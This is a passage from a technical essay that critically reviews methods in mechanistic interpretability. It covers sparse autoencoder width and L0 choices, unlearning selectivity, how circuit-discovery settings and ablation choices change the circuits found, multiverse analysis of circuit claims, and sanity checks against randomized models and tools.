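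The agreement between the score and the classification tasks is good evidence against very low values, but weaker evidence about the upper limit. In one layer of Gemma, the pairwise score was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and *Sparse but Wrong* itself recommends the score mainly for ruling out bad values. The score also rests on the assumption that the true features are close to perpendicular. Latents for related concepts may be similar for good reason, and the score doesn't distinguish this similarity from mixing.

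### Correct without true features?

The argument for a correct L0 depends on there being true features to recover, and Leask and colleagues doubt that an SAE can recover them. The two positions are easier to reconcile because the results from real language models don't depend on that assumption. With 32,768 latents, classification worked best when about 200 were active. That would be a good reason to choose about 200 for classification even if no true features existed, and it fits the advice to choose settings by task.

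If the stronger claim is right, however, it casts some doubt on the evidence about width. The two Gemma SAEs that Leask and colleagues stitched together come from layer 12 and have L0 values of about 42 and 43, whereas *Sparse but Wrong* puts the correct L0 for that layer at 200 to 250. The GPT-2 dictionary behind the Einstein example also has an L0 of 42. The paper gives no comparable estimate for GPT-2, but an SAE that has too few active latents, and so has to bundle correlated features, would be expected to learn a latent that mixes scientists, fame and German.

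Training a dictionary of the same size with an L0 of 200 and running the meta-SAE again would test this. If the meta-SAE no longer split the latents into simpler ones, their lack of atomicity would be mostly due to a poorly chosen L0. The finding that small dictionaries are incomplete would probably still hold, since 768 latents can't cover everything GPT-2 represents, whatever the L0.

Other results cast doubt on whether there is a single correct L0. *Sparse but Wrong* found signs that, at an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed, as if the L0 were too low for the first group and too high for the second. Shi and colleagues describe work by Chanin (2026) on synthetic data with known features, where the most accurate directions and the most accurate pattern of activity came from different L0s. An analyst who wants to steer a model along a direction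 could therefore need a different L0 from one who wants to detect when a concept is present.

Setting width and L0 correctly doesn't guarantee success either. In the synthetic data with 3,200 equally common features, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and the right sparsity explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the features. This evidence supports calling some values of L0 clearly wrong, especially low ones, but not calling any one value right for every purpose.

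Researchers also need to choose the two settings together, and methods for doing so are still immature. An SAE that is too narrow mixes correlated features, much as one with too low an L0 does, and the best L0 depends on the width, as the toy problem with 25 latents showed. Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) propose picking the SAE that gives the shortest total description of the activations. For example, naming one latent takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 and 15 bits in one of 32,768. If the smaller dictionary uses 32 active latents, naming them takes 448 bits. Ignoring the bits needed for the coefficients, the larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it uses at most 29 (435 bits). *Sparse but Wrong* argues that this comparison is fair only between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, which rules out comparing different values of L0 at one width.

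### Width and selective unlearning

If the width should be chosen to suit the task, studies of a single task ought to be more informative than a search for the right dictionary. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested different widths for unlearning, which means removing some of a model's knowledge and keeping the rest, in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They taught four models facts about invented authors, then tried to remove the facts about one author at a time. For each author, they found the latents that were more active on questions about that author than on questions about the others, and turned down the top 50 to 500 while the model ran.

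They measured success by selectivity, the increase in the model's loss on the author to be forgotten divided by the increase on the authors to be kept. A value of 1 means the loss rose equally on both. The bottom row gives the sensitivity score of Barez and colleagues, (max − min)/mean, for each column of their results.

| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
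|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| Sensitivity score | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 0.69 |

By this score, width matters about five times as much for Llama as for GPT-2 Small, and even more for GPT-2 Large. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show that a wider dictionary made GPT-2 Small slightly worse. It also doesn't show that selectivity in GPT-2 Large jumped between 8K and 16K latents. A sweep that began at 16K would have given that model a score of only 0.24. Hatua and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model, layer and width, so the table can't show how much the results would change with a new seed.

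Because selectivity is a ratio, a more selective intervention can still do more harm. Hatua and colleagues also report the changes in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In Llama, going from 4K to 64K latents raised the damage to the forgotten author from 8.2 to 132.7, and to the authors meant to be kept from 3.0 to 23.8. Someone who has to protect the remaining knowledge might well prefer the narrower dictionary. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength of the intervention at each width until the damage to the kept authors was equal. In GPT-2 Medium, the damage to the forgotten author fell from 17.5 to 3.4, and the ratio of the two kinds of damage, calculated from the perplexity changes, went from 2.5 to 2.4. The improved selectivity in the table may therefore come largely from averaging ratios with small denominators.

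To explain the pattern, Hatua and colleagues took the 2,048 latents whose activity differed most between the author to be forgotten and the other authors, then measured the Jaccard overlap between the latents active for each. Those 2,048 latents are half of a 4K dictionary but only about 3% of a 64K one. The selection must include many latents with little connection to the author in the small dictionary but can be much stricter in the large one, so the overlap could fall as the dictionary grows even if the latents were no better separated.

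Hatua and colleagues recognised this and repeated the calculation with every latent that was ever active. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlap dropped from 0.97 to 0.46 with the cut-off, but only from 0.90 to 0.81 without it. The contrast was much the same in GPT-2 Large, so about four-fifths of the apparent improvement in those two models came from the cut-off. In Llama the drop was larger without the cut-off, from 0.94 to 0.33, but nearly all of it happened by 16K latents, while selectivity kept rising up to 64K. Better separation may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't track selectivity closely. Turning down the same number of latents in every dictionary has the same defect as the cut-off, because 500 latents are 12% of the smallest dictionary and less than 1% of the largest.

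L0 is a more serious problem, because Hatua and colleagues don't report it and it very probably changed. Their appendix gives the penalty as a weight times the mean size of the coefficients. If that mean runs over all the latents, as the formula suggests, making the dictionary 16 times as large cuts the penalty on each active latent to a sixteenth. For the GPT-2 models, they also divided the weight by 16 as the dictionary grew by that factor, so the penalty on each active latent fell by a factor of 256. For Llama they kept the weight constant, so it fell by a factor of 16. Wider SAEs therefore probably had more active latents, and the change was probably not the same in the two families of models.

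If *Sparse but Wrong* is right that a low L0 mixes features, a higher L0 alone could have made the latents easier to remove selectively. The difference between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large is still interesting, because they moved in opposite directions under the same penalty rule. Hatua and colleagues used ReLU SAEs throughout to isolate the effect of dictionary size. TopK SAEs with the same $k$ at every width would have isolated it better, because their L0 can't change as the dictionary grows.

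## Circuits: thresholds, units and varying every setting at once

A circuit tool works on the finished model, so trying a new setting only means running the tool again. The computing time for a run varies a good deal. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, needed about 736 hours of GPU time to find 75 circuits with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. Tools that use gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once are much faster, which makes larger sweeps practical.

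### Scoring edges and cutting at a threshold

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the model's output. After swapping the signal on an edge, it checks how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the intact model. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they separate. If $\text{KL}(C)$ is the divergence between the full model and the current circuit $C$, the tool removes edge $e$ when

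$$\text{KL}(C \setminus e) - \text{KL}(C) < \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ limits the damage from each removal, but small losses add up. In the smallest model that Makou and colleagues studied, the threshold was 0.00158 and the tool removed about 890 of the 1,324 edges. The finished circuit had a divergence of 0.24, about 150 times the threshold. In the largest model the divergence was 0.50, nearly 800 times that model's threshold. (The formula printed in their paper leaves out the subtraction, but these figures make sense only with it.) The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how faithful the finished circuit is, and the analyst has to measure that separately.

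To choose a threshold for each model, they tried 11 values from 0.01 down to 0.000001, each 2.5 times smaller than the last. They plotted circuit size against divergence and picked a value that no other value beat on both. Moving one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two or three.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect which ones it keeps. Suppose edges A and B each carry a full copy of the information the model needs. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B still supplies the information. B is then essential, so it stays. If ACDC tests B first, it keeps A instead. The two resulting circuits work equally well, but each keeps a different edge from this pair.

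Gradient methods treat such a pair differently. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the basic version, attribution patching. If $f(x)$ is a component's activation on the original prompt, $f(\tilde{x})$ its activation on the altered one and $M$ the measure of success, the estimated effect of the swap is

$$\Delta M = \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(x)} \cdot \big(f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\big)$$

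Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component, whereas real swaps need a separate forward pass for each. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one component while everything else stays intact. A tiny change to component A may do nothing while component B is in place, and vice versa. Both then score about zero, so a cut-off removes both, which destroys the behaviour.

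This may partly explain why EAP-IG, a refined gradient method, did badly in the same study. In the four larger models, its circuits answered 2% to 15% of prompts correctly, while ACDC circuits of the same size answered 88% to 96%. Another reason, according to Makou and colleagues, is that a method that ranks edges independently can select edges that don't connect into a working path.

### What replaces the signal

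Both kinds of tool need a replacement for the signal they remove. Besides zero and the component's average, a common choice is its value on a different prompt, which papers on circuits usually call resampling. To see how much the three differ, suppose that an attention head outputs two numbers on the Mary-and-John prompts. The first is always 5 and indicates to later layers that a name comes next. The second is 1 if the answer is the first name in the sentence and −1 if it is the second.

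| Replacement | Output in place of (5, 1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | Removes both pieces of information |
| Average over the prompts | (5, 0) | Removes only which name it is |
| Resampled from a prompt with the other answer | (5, −1) | Puts in the wrong name |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that an average or a resampled value removes whatever varies across the prompts and keeps whatever is constant. A circuit found with zeros should therefore include the parts of the model that work out that a name is needed, while a circuit found with averages can leave them out and cover only the choice between the names. Both circuits are correct, because the two methods are used to answer different questions.

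They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a short program, so its correct circuit is known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas setting the edge to zero removes the information and makes the edge seem essential.

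Earlier researchers had included the edge in the correct circuit and then tested three discovery tools, all of which used resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and adapted two of the tools to score edges instead of nodes. All three tools then recovered the circuit perfectly, which showed that their apparent failure had come largely from a mismatch between two settings.

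### Faithfulness scores that depend on the test

The replacement value matters again when the analyst tests a finished circuit by replacing everything outside it. Miller and colleagues varied this test on a well-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. The score is the right name's lead over the wrong one in the circuit, as a percentage of the same lead in the full model. The lead is a difference in logits, the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities. The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%.

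The original study defined its circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing whole nodes. Replacing edges gave much higher scores. When the test also used the word positions specified in the circuit, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a bigger lead than the whole model did. This is awkward because that test matches the original hypothesis best. Scores were lower when signals were replaced with resampled values instead of averages, and when they were replaced at every position in the text. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

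The averaging method also affected the scores. Suppose the right name leads by 4 and 1 on two prompts in the full model, and by 2 and 1.5 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's total lead by the full model's gives 3.5/5, or 70%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 150%, which average 100%. The original paper used the first method, and the second would have given substantially higher scores.

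The circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's lead was close to zero.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same combination of choices to score a circuit. This makes faithfulness scores from different papers hard to compare. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits a tool produces also change with the prompts and settings.

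### Different circuits with the same behaviour

The example with edges A and B suggests that two circuits can look different and still do the same job. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band in the training data, so the task is the same for rare words as for common ones. They used four bands and a mixed condition, with three fresh samples of prompts for each, and ran five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

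In the largest model, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.39 for two circuits from the same band and 0.37 for two from different bands, compared with about 0.01 by chance. In the smallest model, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, so an analyst who compared only the circuits' edges could conclude that the models have partly separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

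They then ran each circuit on prompts from the other bands. In the four larger models, average accuracy was 0.88 to 0.96 on a circuit's own band and 0.86 to 0.95 on the others. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a full circuit. In repeated runs on the same band in the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, but the circuits did equally well on each other's test prompts. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" and think that ACDC picks one of many workable sets of edges. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already found multiple workable circuits in very small networks, where it is possible to check every candidate.

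A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect differences that exist, so the researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised table, depending on the first token. By ablating components directly, they confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can evidently detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

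Calling the circuits "interchangeable" is still a little too strong. In the largest model, circuits found with common words answered only 72% of rarer-word prompts correctly, while circuits found with rarer words answered 92% of common-word prompts correctly. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the common-word circuits' edges. The pattern didn't appear in a second task, in which the model had to choose between "is" and "are".

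One of their main statistics should also be read with care. They report that "band-specific" edges, defined as edges found in only one condition, help other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. But the reported gains equal the entire difference between the core shared by all five conditions and the full circuit. The calculation seems to have added every edge outside that core, including edges shared by two, three or four conditions, which would be expected to help several bands. The statistic is therefore another measure of how well whole circuits transfer and provides no separate evidence about edges unique to one band.

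The replacement value affects this conclusion as well. With resampling, circuits in the three largest models had an advantage of 0.02 to 0.03 in accuracy on their own band. With averages, the advantage was 0.05 to 0.07 but no longer statistically significant. With zeros, it vanished, which the paper treats as a sign that the advantage was an artefact of resampling. But those models had almost no accuracy with zeros, so an advantage could hardly have appeared.

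### Keeping edges or keeping whole nodes

The study also measured the effect of testing a circuit in coarser units than the ones used to define it. Suppose an attention head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three of them. An edge-level test lets the original signal through only those three. A source-level test, which Makou and colleagues say is standard in most work on circuits, lets it through all 200 because the head belongs to the circuit.

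In the largest model, the incomplete core shared by all five conditions answered about 12% of prompts correctly with only its own edges and about 97% when every outgoing edge of the same nodes was kept, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points. Full circuits already scored about 88% in the largest model, so they could gain at most 12 points. The error is greatest for circuits that lack important edges, which are also the ones that most need a strict test.

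Makou and colleagues recommend finding a circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. *Certified Circuits* (2026) takes a similar idea further by running a discovery tool on repeated random subsamples of the data to obtain provable guarantees of stability. Both remedies address variation between samples of data. Repeating a run with the same settings will not reveal whether another replacement value or measure of success would give a different circuit.

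### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists have faced the same problem with data analysis. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed multiverse analysis, which runs the same analysis on every version of the data that reasonable processing choices could produce. They reanalysed a study in which single women reported being less religious at fertile times of the menstrual cycle, while women in relationships reported being more religious. The original researchers had to decide, for example, which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. Five such decisions allowed 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent. The original combination gave a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 gave p-values below the usual limit of 0.05. One would expect about 6 if there were no effect.

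Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) introduced a chart for such results in *Specification Curve*. A specification is one complete set of choices. The upper half of the chart shows the estimate from each specification, sorted from lowest to highest, and marks below it in the lower half show which choices produced it. If one choice appears mostly at the left end and its alternative mostly at the right, the estimate depends on that choice.

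They applied the method to a disputed finding that hurricanes with women's names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant. They also shuffled the names among the hurricanes many times and recalculated the whole curve each time, to see what it would look like if names had no effect.

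A specification belongs in the curve only if it tests the same hypothesis, is statistically valid and isn't a near-copy of another, which can be hard to decide. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping such choices, *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) argues that most multiverse analyses don't explain why the alternatives they include are non-arbitrary. The problem is worse for circuits, because a circuit found with zero ablation and one found with mean ablation may describe different tasks, so a difference between them isn't necessarily a disagreement.

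### Flip rate and modal share

Specification curves suit results that are numbers. For circuits, the analyst can use a fixed rule like Mahale's to turn each one into a short statement, then count how many specifications lead to each statement. The modal share is the proportion that lead to the most common one. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give conclusion $c$, the flip rate, or the chance that two different specifications disagree, is

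$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten specifications split 6/3/1 among three conclusions. Of the 45 pairs, 15 agree on the most common conclusion, 3 agree on the next and none agree on the last, so 27 disagree. The flip rate is 27/45, or 0.6, and the modal share is 6/10, also 0.6.

The modal share and the flip rate are equal here only by coincidence. A robust finding has a high modal share and a low flip rate. The flip rate also distinguishes a split between two conclusions from a scatter across many, even when the modal share is the same. Splits of 5/5 and 5/1/1/1/1/1 both have a modal share of 0.5, but their flip rates are 0.56 and 0.78.

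### Seven settings at once

Mahale's grid of seven settings for GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task, published in August 2026, contained 15,840 specifications, all registered before the main sweep began. Only 7,561 led to a statement. Among those statements, the most common one accounted for 41.1%, and the flip rate was 73.2%, about what 3.7 equally common statements would produce. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late ones.

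Fixing any one setting helped less than one might hope:

| Setting held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Replacement value | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring edges | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Form of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The measure of success had by far the largest effect on the statements, although it explained only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size. A standards body that considered only circuit size would therefore have standardized the wrong setting.

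Edges A and B suggest why the choice of measure matters so much. Either edge is enough if the circuit only has to do the task alone, but the circuit needs both if removing it has to destroy the behaviour. Mahale's grid includes comprehensiveness, which usually tests the effect of removing the circuit, so some of the flips probably occur because the measures test different things, as Miller and colleagues would predict. Differences between measures cannot explain all the flips, because the flip rate was still 59.4% when every specification used the same measure.

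### Why pooled figures mislead

Differences in circuit size account for much of the 73.2%. A threshold rule set the size of each circuit, from 10 to 10,000 edges, and Mahale's statements include both the number and location of the components. Two circuits of very different sizes will therefore usually produce different statements even if they point to the same layers. The published counts imply that about 79% of all pairs had circuits of different sizes, and about 85% of those pairs disagreed.

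Mahale then removed size from the statement, so that it covered only which part of the model matters most, and compared only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1% (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%), which is still well above the random error of the estimate but much lower than the headline figure.

A comparison with random circuits went wrong in the same way. Over all specifications, the discovered circuits flipped more often than random circuits of matching sizes, 73.2% against 67.7%, so the tool seemed worse than random selection. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Some rows from the breakdown explain why:

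| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random selection of 1,000 edges touches all 156 of the model's components, so it always produces the same statement. Random circuits of that size look perfectly stable because they are too spread out to support a specific statement. Mahale concludes that such studies should report every overall figure with a breakdown by circuit size.

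The lesson also applies to the figure of about 27%. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges all led to the same statement, which pulls the average down. Pairs of equal-sized circuits with at most 2,000 edges disagreed about 45% of the time (calculated from the same table). People usually look for a circuit because they want a small part of the model to study, so 45% is probably the more relevant figure, though it includes some remaining information about size in the statement.

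### A proposed rule for regulatory filings

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how a system reaches its decisions. Mahale proposes a rule for claims based on circuits. The provider lists every setting and every value that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns circuits into statements. It then runs the specifications and calculates the modal share $\pi^*$. A statement is fit to file at tolerance $\alpha$ if

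$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

With a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% of the specifications must agree. The 6/3/1 example would pass only with a tolerance of 40% or more, and the GPT-2 result only with 58.9% or more. The provider must also report the flip rate, the share of failed specifications for each setting, and the breakdown behind any pooled figure.

The rule is attractive because the regulator need not decide which settings are correct, but it must still judge whether the list of settings is fair, which may be nearly as difficult. A provider could list only thresholds that produce circuits of 5,000 edges or more. In Mahale's data, every such specification led to the same statement, so the modal share would be 100%, but the circuit would include too much of the model to explain much. The rule also measures only agreement, so a wrong statement will pass if every defensible setting shares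 the same bias.

The evidence for the rule comes from only one small model and one task. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that methods for tracing circuits in the original model do not yet scale to frontier language models, so analysts trace them in an interpretable substitute instead. The substitute would add its own settings.

Another weakness is that 52.3% of the specifications in the grid were discarded, and these were unevenly spread over the measures of success. But even if all 8,279 had agreed with the most common statement, its share would have risen only to about 72%, which is still too low to support the claim.

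Mahale describes the flip rate as a lower bound because the software lacked some defensible options, such as the optimal constant that Li and Janson proposed. But adding options would lower the flip rate if most of the new specifications led to the most common statement.

### Interchangeable circuits or unrelated ones?

The two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other. Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges but nearly the same performance, while Mahale found a median overlap of 4% and almost no agreement in which prompts the circuits answered correctly. Mahale cites this as evidence against the idea that discovery tools choose among equivalent circuits.

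The measure of agreement explains part of the conflict. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts but had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015. Kappa subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance from the observed agreement $p_o$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. This agreement is much higher, but their circuits were also far more accurate. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 79%, of prompts. At 96% accuracy they agree on 92%. The reported range is almost exactly what unrelated errors would produce, so kappa might well be close to zero in this study too. The high agreement mainly means that both circuits usually do the task, not that they fail on the same prompts.

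The circuits also differ in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. In Mahale's study, a third of the statements came from circuits with only 10 edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%. A circuit with 51% accuracy can still count as a success if success is measured by the damage from removing it, but there is no reason to expect two circuits that cannot do the task to behave alike.

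Kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy was high, so poor circuits can't be the only reason it was low. Another possible cause is that some pairs of circuits were scored on different prompts, since the seed selects the test prompts in Mahale's study. Kappa is meaningful only if both circuits in a pair answer the same prompts. Otherwise it would be near zero whatever the circuits did. Calculating kappa only for pairs with the same seed and form of prompt would show whether this is the cause.

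The studies also differed in what they varied. Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts but kept the same tool, measure and replacement value for all 75 circuits, with one threshold per model. Their result supports the view that different samples of data lead to different but equally good circuits. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of changing the measure or the scoring method. Mahale changed all of these, so some of the specifications probably defined different targets, and there is no reason to expect circuits found for different targets to be interchangeable.

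Both findings could therefore be correct. A model may have many routes that perform a task about equally well, and the analyst's settings may affect which one is identified as "the" circuit. If so, high accuracy on other prompts is good evidence that a circuit works but poor evidence that its layers are the ones that matter.

A more direct test would be to rerun Mahale's grid, keep only the circuits that retain at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and score them all on the same set of prompts. Mahale has registered a plan for a second grid of 924 runs, using the same task, on Pythia-160m, one of the five models in the other study. The two studies would then share a model but still use different tasks. Mahale promises to report the results in a revision of the paper, whatever they show, but has reported none so far.

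## Tests of whether an explanation is useful

A circuit can reproduce a model's answers, and a map can stay the same under every reasonable setting, without helping anyone complete a task. Tests of explanations vary widely in how much effort they take and in what passing them shows. The easiest tests check only that a tool's output depends on what the model has learned. The most demanding tests give the tool to a person or an AI agent with a task and measure how often they succeed.

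### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran attribution methods on trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and ran the methods again. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps stay much the same after such changes can't help anyone debug a network, because debugging depends on what the network has learned.

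Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many of the network's layers were randomized. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images similar to the maps from the methods that failed.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. The maps' rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero when they kept the signs.

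This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the network's average gradient for that pixel. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline is black. If a trained network's average gradients are 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the scores are 0, 0, 0.40 and 0.54. If a random network's average gradients are −0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and −0.6, the scores are 0, 0, 0.40 and −0.54. Without the signs, the two maps are identical. Black pixels score zero in any network, so much of the map comes from the picture itself.

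*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the check depends on the images, so failing it isn't always decisive. When each image contained several objects and the label depended on only one of them, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those it produced for a random network. With a single object on a plain background, there may be little else for any map to highlight.

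Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to SAEs trained on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each latent from passages that activate it, then used the description to judge which marked words in other passages also activate it. In the larger models, these judgments were about as accurate for latents from the random copies as for latents from the trained models. The result held for dictionaries with 16 to 128 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

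A random network's activations still carry information about the current word, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Latents from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, while latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety. A good description score therefore shows that a latent responds to a pattern someone can describe, but not that the model learned that pattern.

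Other scores separate trained and random models better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared the two in a 2025 update to *SAEBench*, their suite of SAE tests. SAEs from the trained Pythia-1B scored significantly higher than SAEs from a random version on nearly all the tests. Karvonen and colleagues add that the size of the gap is hard to interpret because most of the tests are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

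*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple classifier could use the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive.

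The paper calls avoiding such errors a low bar. It suggests also comparing the trained model with less thoroughly randomised ones, such as a model with one random block or an earlier training checkpoint. These comparisons are more informative because a tool that distinguishes a trained model from a fully randomised one may still miss everything the model learned in the second half of training.

### Randomising the tool

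The opposite check leaves the model alone and randomises part of the tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The frozen-decoder version kept its latent directions at their random starting values. The frozen-encoder version did the same with the weights that determine when each latent is active. The "soft-frozen" decoder version could adjust its latent directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. Most comparisons used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

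The soft-frozen version did almost as well as the ordinary SAE. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%, and its latents had a description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

That conclusion is fair, but the soft-frozen SAE is far from random. The limit leaves plenty of room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. Even the best of tens of thousands of random directions would usually reach only about 0.1 in a space this large, as the earlier figure for random dictionaries suggests. The two fully frozen versions explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had description scores above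 0.7.

The comparison on RAVEL, a test of whether latents can change one fact without disturbing related ones, also makes the frozen versions look better than they are. For example, the researcher copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) but still gives French as the language spoken there (the isolation score). The final score is the average of the two. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at higher values of L0, and the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, which Korznikov and colleagues call surprisingly good. But copying nothing would give a cause score of 0 and a perfect isolation score, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder's gain over that baseline was between a third and a half of the ordinary SAE's.

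The probing result is more damaging. Probing here means predicting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single latent that tracks it best. At an L0 of 225, the frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE's accuracy of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. With more than 70,000 latents, one will probably track sentiment fairly well by luck. Larger dictionaries make this more likely, so anyone who compares widths by this test should run the frozen baseline at each width.

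Researchers usually compare a circuit with a random set of components of the same size. All 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues found did better than each of 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports the same result for 12 circuits across six models. Where it could calculate a ratio, the circuits did 1.2 to 7.2 times as well as the random ones.

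Beating a random circuit is also a weak test. Suppose the information has to pass through three particular edges in a row. A circuit that keeps a random 2% of edges includes all three with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million, so nearly any connected path will beat it. A connected subgraph of equal size or the circuit for an unrelated task would be a fairer baseline. Random circuits can also serve as a baseline for stability, but Mahale found that this works only if the circuits being compared are the same size.

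### Models with a known answer

An explanation can pass these checks and still be wrong. To test directly whether it is right, researchers need a model or a dataset whose workings they already know.

Every feature was equally common in the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues. In a more realistic version, the 3,200 features range in frequency from about 6% of samples to a few per million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has captured a rare behaviour in a real model.

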